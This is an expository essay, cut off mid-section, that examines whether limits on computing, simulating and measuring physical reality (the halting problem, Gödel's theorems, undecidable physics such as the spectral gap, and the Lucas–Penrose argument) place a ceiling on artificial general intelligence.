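# Do limits on simulating and measuring physical reality limit artificial general intelligence?

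## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Some physicists, philosophers and cognitive scientists argue that nobody can build one, or that any such machine would run into a fixed ceiling, because there are limits on what anyone can compute, simulate or measure about the physical world. Their arguments draw on very different material, from mathematical logic to the study of brains, but most of them have the same general form:

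1. No one can fully simulate, measure or model physical reality, or the human brain as a part of it.
2. General intelligence requires doing so.
3. Therefore AGI is impossible, or bounded.

The computer scientist Peter Denning offers a recent example. According to SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence*, he holds that much of what people know is tacit: they have common sense and practical skills that they cannot put into words or symbols. Computers can process only what has a physical encoding, so he thinks human-level AI unlikely. A virtuoso violinist, he points out, cannot describe to a pupil how to play beautifully. That is true, but pupils do become virtuosos, by listening and practising, and they manage it without the missing description. The example leaves open whether a machine that learns from examples needs the description either. (Denning adds that a robot without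 a biological body could not grasp how the musician feels, which is a claim about experience more than about performance.)

Authors who argue this way reach different conclusions. The strongest is that no machine can match humans. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue for it from the complexity of the brain, and John Lucas and Roger Penrose from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. A much weaker conclusion is that every physical reasoner has limits, whether made of neurons or silicon. This is compatible with machines that equal or far outdo people, since the limits may lie well above both.

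Other arguments support only the conclusion that humans could never obtain the program for general intelligence, even if one exists. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, takes Landgrebe and Smith to have shown something close to this, that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, but not that it is logically impossible. Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus, which fits that reading fairly well. But even a proof that nobody could work out the program on paper would not show that humans could never obtain it. Evolution produced human brains without a model of them, and developers of machine-learning systems do not write by hand the rules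 that their systems end up following.

### What no program can decide

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computer that is still the standard for what is computable. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of squares and a head that reads one symbol at a time. A finite table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which internal state the machine enters next. A universal Turing machine can read any other machine's rules from its own tape and follow them, as a laptop runs software. Something is computable if a Turing machine could obtain it by a finite procedure, with no limit on time or memory.

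Even this idealised machine has limits. The best known is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will finish or run for ever. Suppose a program H could take the text of any program, together with an input, and always correctly print "halts" or "loops". A programmer could then use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program, D uses H to find out what that program does when it receives its own text as input. D then loops for ever if H prints "halts", and stops if H prints "loops".

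When D runs on its own text, it loops if H prints "halts" for this case and halts if H prints "loops". H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

Logicians call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable when no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. Questions about whether a given program halts form such a class, although the answer is easy to find for many individual programs. Running a program will eventually show that it halts if it does, but waiting can never show that it runs forever. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes sets like the set of halting programs as semi-decidable, meaning that a mechanical method can list the members one after another, but no mechanical method can sort members from non-members.

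The same distinction underlies Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, meaning sets of axioms with rules of inference so explicit that a machine could check any proof. If such a system is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation) and can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then it can neither prove nor disprove some statements in its own language.

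A rough version follows from the halting problem. Suppose a formal system proves nothing false about programs and settles whether each one halts. Given any program, a computer could search through the system's proofs, shortest first, until it found one that settles whether the program halts. That computer would do what H does, which is impossible, so any formal system that proves nothing false about programs must leave some halting questions open.

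The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that unprovability is always relative to a particular system, so Gödel did not, contrary to a common belief, find truths that nobody can prove. A statement that one system cannot prove is trivially provable in another that has it as an axiom, though the second system will have unprovable statements of its own. The theorem does not apply to some useful theories. The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition alone is complete and decidable, and so is Euclidean geometry in its standard logical form.

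Neither proof depends on what the reasoner is made of. A person who tackled halting questions by a fixed method would fail on some of them, just as H does. Exempting humans requires showing that human thinking follows no such method, which Lucas and Penrose try to do.

Intractability is a different obstacle. A problem is intractable when it can be solved in principle, but the computation needed for its hardest instances grows too fast with their size to be feasible. One example is deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Checking every assignment always gives the right answer, but a formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ assignments. For 300 variables that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody has found a method that avoids this kind of growth on every formula, and most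 computer scientists doubt that one exists. Yet engineers who verify computer chips routinely solve formulas with many thousands of variables, because those formulas have a structure that the hardest ones lack. Anyone who argues that worst-case intractability limits AGI therefore has to show that an intelligent machine would need to solve the hard instances.

### Procedures and physics

Turing machines are mathematical objects, so connecting them with brains or weather requires a further claim. Two such claims have confusingly similar names.

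A common form of the Church–Turing thesis, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. A method is "effective" if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions that a clerk with pencil and paper could follow without any insight. Because that notion is informal, no one can prove the thesis, but the evidence for it is strong. Gödel, Church and Turing each proposed a precise definition of the computable functions, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent. The entry warns that writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand the thesis. One mistake is to infer from it that a computer can do whatever a brain does. That follows only if everything a brain does amounts to following an effective method, which the thesis does not establish.

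The claim about physics came later, when Deutsch (1985) proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Simulating a system means running rules that reproduce its behaviour step by step, either exactly or to a stated accuracy. Deutsch's "perfect" simulation is exact, which means that no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the computer, treated as a black box, apart from the original system. If the outcomes are random, their probabilities must match. A computer operates by "finite means" if each step involves only a finite part of the machine and follows a rule that can be stated finitely.

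In this strict form, the principle fails for an ordinary Turing machine in a world of classical physics. Classical quantities vary continuously, so a classical system has a continuum of possible states, but there are only countably many finite inputs to put on a tape. This argument doesn't rule out approximation to any chosen accuracy, which is what people normally mean by simulating a continuous system. Deutsch proposed a universal quantum computer, which he argued could perfectly simulate every real finite system, as far as present knowledge of physics goes. A Turing machine can still compute every function from integers to integers that his quantum computer can.

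The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, as people now call it, is a conjecture. In 2004, the physicist Nielsen treated it as an open problem that had attracted little attention from scientists. Deutsch considered it empirical, like the laws of thermodynamics, and saw nothing paradoxical in a physical theory that contradicted it. Such a theory might predict a device that determines, within a fixed time, whether any given program halts. A computer that ran programs one after another could refute the theory by finding one that halts but that the device had indicated would not. Computation that no Turing machine can perform is called hypercomputation, and no one has found it in nature.

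Deutsch's discussion of pocket calculators shows that he sees computation as physical. Calculators can add because the laws of physics happen to permit objects whose behaviour mirrors addition. Under other laws, addition might have been uncomputable, although mathematicians could still have defined it. People trust calculators because they trust the physical theory that the designers used, not because they have checked the answers, since checking only compares one machine with another.

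If the principle is true, some program reproduces the behaviour of a human brain, which is a finite physical system, and therefore matches humans. The principle doesn't limit the computing resources that program would need or show how to find it. If the principle is false, the consequences depend on where it fails. For example, hypercomputation in some exotic process near a black hole would not make the brain any less computable.

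### Simulating, predicting, proving and acting

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four different tasks as one, and an ordinary chess program is enough to separate them.

Someone can simulate the program by copying its code to another computer or by working through the code by hand. The simulation goes through the same steps as the original and finds the same moves.

Prediction means stating the program's next move before the program makes it. This requires more than the code, because the move also depends on the position on the board, the time left on the clock, the contents of the machine's memory and perhaps a random number. A person with a perfect copy of the code could still predict badly if they didn't know the program's present state. Limits on measurement make prediction worse by restricting what can be known about that state.

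Proving that the program never loses is even harder, because the claim covers every possible game and no number of wins can prove it. Chess is finite, so a complete search could in principle determine whether the claim is true, but it would take far too long on any computer.

A chess program acts well if it finds strong moves in the time available. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that it is not particularly difficult today to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human player in history. Such a program does not simulate Carlsen's brain and cannot predict his every reply, and its programmers have no proof of perfect play.

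Failure at one of these tasks therefore does not necessarily mean failure at the others, and one inference from limits on proof to limits on simulation has already been challenged. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, inferred from incompleteness and undecidability that the universe cannot be a simulation. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replied with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The grid can act as a universal computer, so no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. A laptop can still run the game, because working out the next step never requires an answer to that question. Redden argues that showing no computer can simulate the universe would require evidence that nature performs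 hypercomputation. His reply is a short preprint by an author working on his own, but the example is easy to check and establishes the distinction between proving and simulating.

### What counts as general intelligence

The claim that general intelligence requires complete simulation or perfect knowledge is hard to assess without first choosing a definition of "general intelligence", and there are many.

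In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weight each at 10%. They explicitly do not mean a superhuman combination of everything that educated people collectively know. GPT-4 scored 27% on their tests and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both, but the definition does not depend on their scores.

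Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, also take humans as their standard and conclude that AGI has arrived. They require sufficient breadth and depth of ability, which a calculator or a chess program is too narrow to have, but not perfection. According to Johnson's University of California account of the article, they weigh tiers of evidence, from adequate conversation through olympiad gold medals to revolutionary discoveries, and judge that leading language models already meet the first two. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that this reasoning is circular because engineers built these systems to produce the behaviour that the tests reward.

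The two verdicts differ in large part because the definitions differ on how even a machine's abilities must be. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, finds that the systems in the 2025 study fail the well-educated-adult standard because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and the systems have serious gaps. These gaps may or may not be permanent. Neither definition requires a machine to answer every question or foresee every event.

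Definitions at the other extreme do come close to requiring that. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence" measures how well an agent achieves its goals across all computable environments. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this as a target because, they argue, no system with finite resources could perform strongly on so many tasks: an agent that divided a finite supply of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They also criticize human-level definitions. They think the word "general" is misused when applied to humans, who are bad at chess by any objective measure and feel general only because they cannot see their own blind spots.

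Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. The dispute is partly about what "general" means, and on either side's position, whether AGI is impossible depends on that definition. If "general" means strong performance on every computable task, AGI may well be impossible, and humans are not general intelligences either. If it means matching a well-educated adult, then billions of physical systems, human brains, already do it, and anyone who calls it impossible for machines must identify something that brains have and machines cannot get.

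A limit is shared if it applies to both humans and machines, and machine-only if it applies to computers but not human minds. A shared limit may matter for science or mathematics, but it cannot by itself keep machines below the human level. Anyone who argues from the limits of simulation or measurement to the limits of AGI therefore has to establish whether the limit also applies to humans and whether intelligence needs what the limit makes impossible.

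## Undecidability theorems about physical systems

Turing and Gödel proved their theorems about abstract machines and formal systems. Since the 1980s, physicists and mathematicians have also found undecidable questions about particles, magnets and fluids. Nearly all of their proofs use the same method. The researchers design a physical system that simulates a universal Turing machine, and they choose a property that the system has if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a system has the property would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

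### Computing with a particle or a fluid

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed that a single moving particle can simulate a Turing machine. The particle's position stores the whole tape. Suppose the tape contains only 0s and 1s. The symbols to the right of the machine's head form a binary fraction, so 1011 becomes 0.1011, which is 11/16. The symbols to the left form another fraction, and the two numbers together fix a point on a flat surface. When the head moves one square to the right, the right-hand fraction loses its leading digit and the left-hand fraction gains it. This stretches one coordinate by a factor of two and squeezes the other. Moore stored the machine's internal state in a few extra digits.

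A particle bouncing off curved mirrors can do the stretching and squeezing. It flies up through the surface, reflects off the mirrors and returns from below at a new point, which completes one step of the computation. Moore needed only finitely many mirrors, because a Turing machine has a finite table of rules and each rule covers one patch of the surface. The halting state corresponds to another patch, so determining whether the particle will ever pass through that patch is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every starting point. The same is true of determining whether the path ever repeats, and of almost any other question about the particle's long-term behaviour.

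This is a different obstacle from chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors in the measured starting position grow until the prediction is useless, but someone who had every digit of that position could often predict easily. In the standard example that Moore discusses, finding the state *t* steps ahead only requires looking up digits *t* places further along. With his particle, even someone who knew the starting position perfectly would in general have no quicker way to find out what it will do than to follow it step by step.

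Some individual cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved. Moore's example of a hard case was a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts only if it finds one. Andrew Wiles has since proved the theorem, which shows that the machine never halts.

Moore called his systems "somewhat contrived", though he thought it plausible that the motion of three bodies under gravity is equally complex. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that even for a simpler system, a ball bouncing on a flat, finite table, no algorithm can determine for every starting point whether the ball reaches a given place or repeats its path.

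Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, found a steady flow of a frictionless fluid, obeying the Euler equations, in which a drifting particle carries out the steps of any Turing machine. This flow is in a curved three-dimensional space rather than ordinary space. Flows in ordinary space can do the same, but Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2024) acknowledge in *Towards a Fluid computer* that theirs have infinite energy and so do not correspond to physical fluids.

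All these constructions need unlimited time, and Moore's also needs unlimited precision, because it encodes the tape in the digits of the particle's position. On a surface one metre across, 34 binary digits locate the particle to within the width of an atom. About 116 digits reach the Planck length, roughly 10⁻³⁵ metres, below which many physicists doubt that distance means anything. A Turing machine that runs forever may need millions of squares of tape or more, with no upper limit.

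The halting problem is decidable for a computer with a fixed amount of memory. A computer with *b* bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ possible states. If it has not halted after 2ᵇ steps, it has been in some state twice, and since the same state always leads to the same next state, it will loop forever. An observer can therefore find out whether it halts by waiting 2ᵇ steps, although for any real computer this would take far too long to be practical.

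### The spectral gap

Some undecidable questions concern energy levels rather than motion. The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference in energy between its lowest-energy state, the ground state, and the next state up. It determines much of how a material behaves at low temperatures. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) considered square grids of *L* × *L* identical quantum particles, each interacting only with its nearest neighbours. A small table of numbers completely describes the interactions. The system is gapped if the gap stays above some fixed positive value as *L* grows towards infinity, and gapless if the energy levels above the ground state merge into a continuum. Cubitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always tell from the table whether a system is gapped or gapless, even when it is guaranteed to be one or the other.

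Cubitt and colleagues encode a Turing machine's computation in a ground state, using Richard Feynman's idea of choosing interactions so that the ground state contains the entire history of the computation, with all its steps in superposition. They put the machine's input into the digits of a number in the interaction table, and a quantum algorithm reads it off at the start of the computation. They also attach a small energy penalty to the halting state, so that the ground state has slightly more energy if the machine halts.

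On its own, this difference shrinks to zero as the grid grows. The proof therefore adds a second layer to the grid, a pattern of tiles that covers the plane without repeating and contains squares of larger and larger sizes. A copy of the computation runs along one edge of each square, on a tape as long as the edge. If the machine halts, every square large enough for it to finish adds an energy penalty. The number of such squares grows with the area of the grid, so the total penalty grows without limit. If the machine never halts, there is no penalty. Finally, the proof couples both layers to a system known to be gapless. A growing penalty raises that system's continuum of energy levels and leaves a gap, so the combined system is gapped if the machine halts and gapless if it does not.

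They also proved that, for any consistent set of axioms for mathematics that a computer could list, there are particular grids for which the axioms neither prove nor disprove that a gap exists.

The spectral-gap theorem depends on the grid growing without limit. A real sample has a fixed size, so its energies come from a finite matrix and a computer can calculate its gap to any accuracy, although the computation required grows exponentially with the number of particles. The theorem is still meaningful, despite an objection to the contrary mentioned in the survey *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022), because physicists often study large samples by calculating small ones and extrapolating, and Cubitt and colleagues showed that this can fail badly. Some of their systems look gapless up to a certain size and then suddenly acquire a gap, and no algorithm can compute that size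 from the interactions.

Cubitt and colleagues also acknowledged that their models are highly artificial, that each particle needs an enormous number of possible states, and that they did not know whether the result would survive small changes to the interactions. A later version of the theorem, about chains of particles, does not survive all such changes. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that adding one term to the interactions, which can be arbitrarily weak, makes the gap decidable.

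In the chain, special markers divide the particles into segments, and each segment serves as a tape. The proof needs many segments just long enough for the machine to halt, so each marker must add almost exactly as much energy as it removes. The net reduction is tiny and shrinks extremely fast as segments lengthen. For a segment of ten particles, it is already below 10⁻³⁰⁸ in the model's natural units. If each marker adds slightly more energy, then beyond some critical length the extra energy exceeds the reduction. Only computations that halt within that length can then affect the gap, and a computer can check them all. No laboratory could tune a material finely enough to prevent this. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia say it is unclear whether the two-dimensional theorem is similarly fragile, because its tile pattern is much more rigid than the chain's markers.

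In 2021, Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto published a related theorem about thermalisation. An isolated system thermalises if it settles into equilibrium, as hot and cold water do when mixed in a sealed flask. The theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every quantum system of many particles, whether that system will thermalise. This theorem is also about infinitely large systems. For finite ones, *The Complexity of Thermalization in Finite Quantum Systems* (2025) and *More on Intractability of Thermalization* (2025) study how much computation it takes to determine whether a system will thermalise.

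These theorems, like Turing's and Gödel's, apply to humans as much as to computers, unless human thought can do something no algorithm can. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that such examples "place major limitations on what we humans can come up with".

### An uncomputable wave

In all the examples so far, a computer can follow the system for any finite time, and only the system's behaviour over infinite time or at infinite size is undecidable. But in 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found that the wave equation, a standard equation of physics, can have an uncomputable solution even when its starting conditions are computable. A number is computable if some program can print it to any accuracy requested.

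A simplified construction shows how this can happen. Imagine a sound wave that starts at rest and looks the same in every direction from a central point. Let *f*(*r*) be the starting pressure at distance *r* from the centre, relative to the surrounding air, and let *f*′(*r*) be its slope, the rate at which the pressure changes with distance. If the wave travels one unit of distance per unit of time, the wave equation gives the pressure at the centre at time *t* as

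*f*(*t*) + *t f*′(*t*).

The pressure at time 1 therefore depends on the slope of the starting wave at distance 1.

We can number all computer programs and have a computer run them side by side, listing each one when it halts. For the *k*th program on the list, we add a ripple to the starting wave at distance 1. The ripple is no higher than 2⁻ᵏ, but its slope at that point is 2⁻ᵖ, where *p* is the program's number. The starting pressure is computable because later ripples are too low to matter much. The first 20 give the pressure to within a millionth. The slope at distance 1 is not computable, because it is the sum of 2⁻ᵖ over all the programs that halt, so its *p*th binary digit is 1 if program *p* halts and 0 if it doesn't. If program 1 halts only after a trillion years, its ripple will be far too low to notice, but it will still add 1/2 to the slope.

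The reply is that no physical wave looks like this. *Goedel and Physics* attributes the uncomputability to starting conditions that are not very smooth. The slope of a very low but steep ripple has to change abruptly, and the construction needs ripples whose slopes change more and more abruptly, without limit. If the rate at which the slope changes never exceeds some known number *M*, the slope is easy to compute. The difference between the pressures at distances 1 and 1 + *h*, divided by *h*, gives the slope at distance 1 with an error of at most *Mh*/2, which a small enough *h* makes as small as required.

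Real sound waves have limits of this kind, because air consists of molecules and a pressure ripple much narrower than the space between them is meaningless. Pour-El and Richards's theorem shows that a continuous equation can produce uncomputable values from computable ones, but not that anything in nature does so.

### From quantum gravity to the claim that the universe cannot be simulated

Faizal and colleagues draw a much larger conclusion from undecidability. They argue that the universe is not a simulation because no algorithm can fully describe the physical world.

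They begin by treating a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, with a language for describing fields, curvature and causal relations, axioms that a computer could list, and mechanical rules of inference. They require it to be consistent, to include elementary arithmetic and to predict all physical phenomena. Nobody has such a theory, but most of this is reasonable, since any successful theory has to reproduce the calculations of ordinary physics, which use arithmetic. The last requirement is ambiguous, however, because predicting all physical phenomena is not the same as proving every true sentence in the theory's language. Newton's theory of gravity predicts the positions of the planets without proving every truth about whole numbers that a physicist could write in its notation.

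Next, they apply Gödel's first theorem, which implies that some sentences in the theory's language are true of the natural numbers but unprovable. They then state, without a derivation, that these sentences correspond to physical facts such as the particular microstate of a black hole, the exact arrangement of its smallest constituents. *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation*, a hostile essay on Substack last updated in January 2026, objects that a Gödel sentence is a specially built statement of arithmetic and a microstate is a physical configuration, so linking them would require an explicit encoding and a way to measure the result. Cubitt and colleagues did build such an encoding for the spectral gap, which shows that a link between Gödel's theorem and physics is possible, but they needed an infinite grid to do it.

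The argument uses two more theorems in the same way. Gödel's second theorem implies that a theory of this kind could not prove its own consistency, and a theorem of Alfred Tarski's implies that it could not define truth for its own sentences. Neither prevents a computer from calculating what the theory predicts. A program can calculate the orbits of the planets without proving that arithmetic is consistent or defining truth.

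#### Chaitin's theorem

The letter also relies on Gregory Chaitin's theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A string of a million 7s has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. Most long strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Chaitin proved that for every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, there is a number *c* such that the system cannot prove that any specific string has complexity greater than *c*.

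The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a system could prove that some string has a complexity above a billion bits. A program could then search the system's proofs for the first one of this kind and print its string. That program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so it would have printed a string that no program of its length can print.

Faizal and colleagues give a false version of the theorem, in which any sentence whose own complexity exceeds the system's limit is undecidable within the system. Let *n* be a number of a billion digits with no description much shorter than itself, and consider the sentence "*n* = *n*". Any program that prints this sentence could, with a few more instructions, print *n* alone, so the sentence is about as complex as *n*. Yet the system can prove it in one line, because everything is equal to itself. Chaitin's theorem limits proofs about complexity,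 so the system cannot prove that *n* is this complex.

In a companion paper, *Application of Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem to Quantum Gravity*, Faizal, Shabir and Khan (2025) state the theorem in roughly its correct form and apply it to spacetime foam, the tiny fluctuations that many physicists expect in space and time at the Planck length. They suppose that the limit for a theory of quantum gravity is a million bits and that a gravitational-wave detector records a signal that takes ten million bits to describe. They conclude that the theory fails to capture nine million bits of the signal.

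This conclusion doesn't follow even from the correct theorem. The theory could not prove that the record was so complex, but it could still allow such a record, and a computer could generate one like it. A short program with access to random numbers can produce ten million bits, and the complexity of almost every output will be close to its length.

Their method of estimating complexity is also doubtful. They add up roughly the number of bits needed to write down each reading at the detector's precision. For a million readings of a pure tone a thousand times stronger than the noise, this gives about nine million bits, but a few lines of code could print all the readings.

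#### The external truth predicate

To get round the limits of formal systems, Faizal and colleagues add what they call an external truth predicate, *T*, which certifies sentences as true. No algorithm could list all of *T*'s axioms. The researchers call the resulting theory of quantum gravity a "Meta-Theory of Everything" and say it can certify every Gödel sentence and pick out individual black-hole microstates.

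The letter's conditions on *T* don't allow this. One of them requires every sentence certified by *T* to hold in every model of the original theory, meaning every structure that satisfies the theory's axioms. But by Gödel's completeness theorem, a sentence of first-order logic, the kind the letter uses, is provable from a set of axioms if it holds in all their models. As written, then, *T* can certify only sentences the original theory already proves, not the unprovable ones it was meant to supply. Requiring only that the sentences be true of the actual natural numbers could fix this. Mathematicians can define a set of that kind, although no algorithm can list it.

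Its existence in mathematics would not show that it has any role in nature. Faizal and colleagues claim that it does, and they offer the undecidability theorems of physics as evidence. For example, they argue that because thermalisation is undecidable in general, the emergence of smooth spacetime from something more basic must include steps that no algorithm can control. But although no algorithm can determine for every possible system whether it thermalises, each system in the theorem evolves according to rules that a computer can follow, so the undecidability of the general question is not evidence that any of these systems does anything uncomputable.

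### Running the Game of Life

Faizal and colleagues conclude that any algorithm could reproduce at most the computable part of physics and would leave out the truths that *T* certifies, so no simulation of the universe could be complete. Redden replied with the example of the Game of Life, and working through it shows where the argument fails.

The game takes place on an unlimited grid of square cells, each alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

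In a horizontal row of three live cells, the middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The cells directly above and below the middle one each have three live neighbours, so they come alive. The row becomes a column, which by the same reasoning turns back into a row at the next step, so the pattern alternates for ever.

Other patterns are much harder to foresee. One arrangement of five cells, the R-pentomino, grows and changes for 1,103 steps before it settles into still shapes, repeating shapes and a few that travel away. Another five-cell pattern, the glider, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal. Streams of gliders can carry signals, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0, and their collisions can act as logic gates. With enough of these parts, a player can build a pattern that runs any program.

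Suppose a player of Conway's Game of Life builds a pattern that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether the pattern will ever stop, because nobody has proved or disproved Goldbach's conjecture that no such number exists. A laptop can still run the pattern, because each step only requires counting each cell's live neighbours.

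A small change to the rules would make the game impossible to simulate. Suppose a particular cell came alive at step *n* if and only if the *n*th computer program halts. No computer could run this version, because no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it halts. To show that the universe cannot be simulated, Faizal and colleagues would need evidence that its laws resemble the rules of this modified game. The theorems they cite are about the kind of questions that already arise in the original game, which a computer can simulate.

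Redden's reply also has a weakness. He says that nobody has shown hypercomputers to be physically realisable "due to the Church-Turing thesis", but that thesis is about effective methods and does not restrict physical processes. His main point does not depend on this claim. He has shown that the argument fails, though this does not establish that the universe is computable.

Faizal and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Redden. Their paper on Chaitin's theorem, published before his comment, narrows the dispute because they accept in it that physicists have obtained virtually all verified predictions by calculations a Turing machine could carry out. They claim only that some further phenomena, at the Planck scale, are uncomputable, and they think gravitational-wave detectors might observe the effects. Their account of spacetime foam gives no way to distinguish such an effect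 from ordinary randomness.

### Evidence for hypercomputation

Finding hypercomputation in nature would change this assessment, but it would be difficult to recognise. Suppose someone built a device that seemed to solve the halting problem. Running a program could confirm an answer of "halts", but confirming "runs for ever" would require a proof. No number of correct answers would be conclusive, since an ordinary computer could give the same answers from a long enough stored list.

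People would have reason to trust such a device only if they trusted the physics behind it, as with Deutsch's pocket calculators. Convincing evidence would therefore need a well-tested theory that makes measurable predictions that no Turing machine can compute. It would also need a device based on that theory that repeatedly gave correct answers to questions that mathematicians settled only later, and nobody has produced either the theory or the device.

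Some versions of quantum gravity are candidates for the theory. According to *Goedel and Physics*, Robert Geroch and James Hartle considered versions that predict measurable quantities as a sum of terms that no Turing machine can list. But experiments have not confirmed any theory of this kind, and a sum can sometimes be found without listing all its terms.

There are also designs for devices, and *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability* (Bulin, 2025) lists several. One type would use paths through spacetime that loop back into their own past. Another would exploit gravity's effect on time. A computer would run for ever along one path through spacetime while its user, on another, waited a finite time. If the program halted, the computer would send a signal, so a user who had received no signal by the end of the wait would know that the program never halts. This design requires a kind of spacetime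 that no one has observed and a computer with unlimited memory that never breaks down. Analogue machines that calculate with exact real numbers face the same difficulty as Moore's particle, because noise would wipe out all but the first few digits.

A long enough series of quantum measurements produces outcomes that no program could have printed in advance. An idealised infinite sequence of fair coin flips is uncomputable with probability 1, because there are vastly more infinite sequences than programs. But such a sequence doesn't solve the halting problem or any other problem someone might set. A simulation with its own source of random numbers can match the probabilities, which is all that Deutsch's definition of perfect simulation requires.

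Faizal and colleagues believe that one physical system, the human mind, goes beyond computation. Following Lucas and Penrose, they hold that mathematicians can recognise truths that no algorithm can reach. If that is right, undecidability limits machines but not people, and machines may never match human mathematicians.

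## Gödel's theorem and the claim that human understanding is not algorithmic

Turing's and Gödel's theorems limit any reasoner that follows a fixed procedure. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argue that Gödel's theorem shows human mathematicians do not follow one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that if Lucas is right, the human mind is not a computer, and nobody could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human, even in principle.

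### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A machine has finitely many parts and follows definite rules, so it corresponds to a formal system. Its starting assumptions are the axioms, its operations are the rules of inference, and the statements it can produce as true are the theorems.
2. A machine that matches a human mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
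3. By Gödel's first theorem, the system's language then contains a sentence, its Gödel sentence, that amounts to "This sentence is unprovable in the system". The machine cannot prove it.
4. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true, since it is indeed unprovable in the system.
5. The human can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine does not match the human mind.
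6. The same reasoning applies to every consistent machine, so no machine matches the human mind.

Lucas allows the machine to choose at random among valid steps, but it still cannot reach a statement that no series of valid steps leads to.

Turing had considered an argument of this kind in 1950. He pointed out that a person who answers a question that one machine can't answer correctly has not outdone all machines at once, because another machine could give the right answer. Lucas replies that he doesn't need to outdo them all at once, just as there is always a number larger than any given number, though no number is larger than all the others. Anyone who thinks that the mind is a machine must be willing to specify which machine, and Lucas can then find its Gödel sentence. They may build a better machine that has this sentence as an axiom, but the new machine will have its own Gödel sentence.

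### Adding the missing axiom

Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, is a useful example for judging whether a human can always outdo a formal system. Let Con(PA) be the statement that no proof in PA ends in "0 = 1". Since an inconsistent system proves everything, this amounts to saying that PA is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA). The logician Feferman notes in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that PA does prove that Con(PA) is equivalent to PA's Gödel sentence, so adding either one as an axiom has the same effect.

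A mathematician who trusts PA can add the missing statement and then repeat the step:

- PA(1) = PA + Con(PA)
- PA(2) = PA(1) + Con(PA(1))
- PA(3) = PA(2) + Con(PA(2)), and so on.

Each system proves the Gödel sentence of the one before it, but not its own. A computer can produce the endless series because only the description of the axioms changes from one consistency statement to the next.

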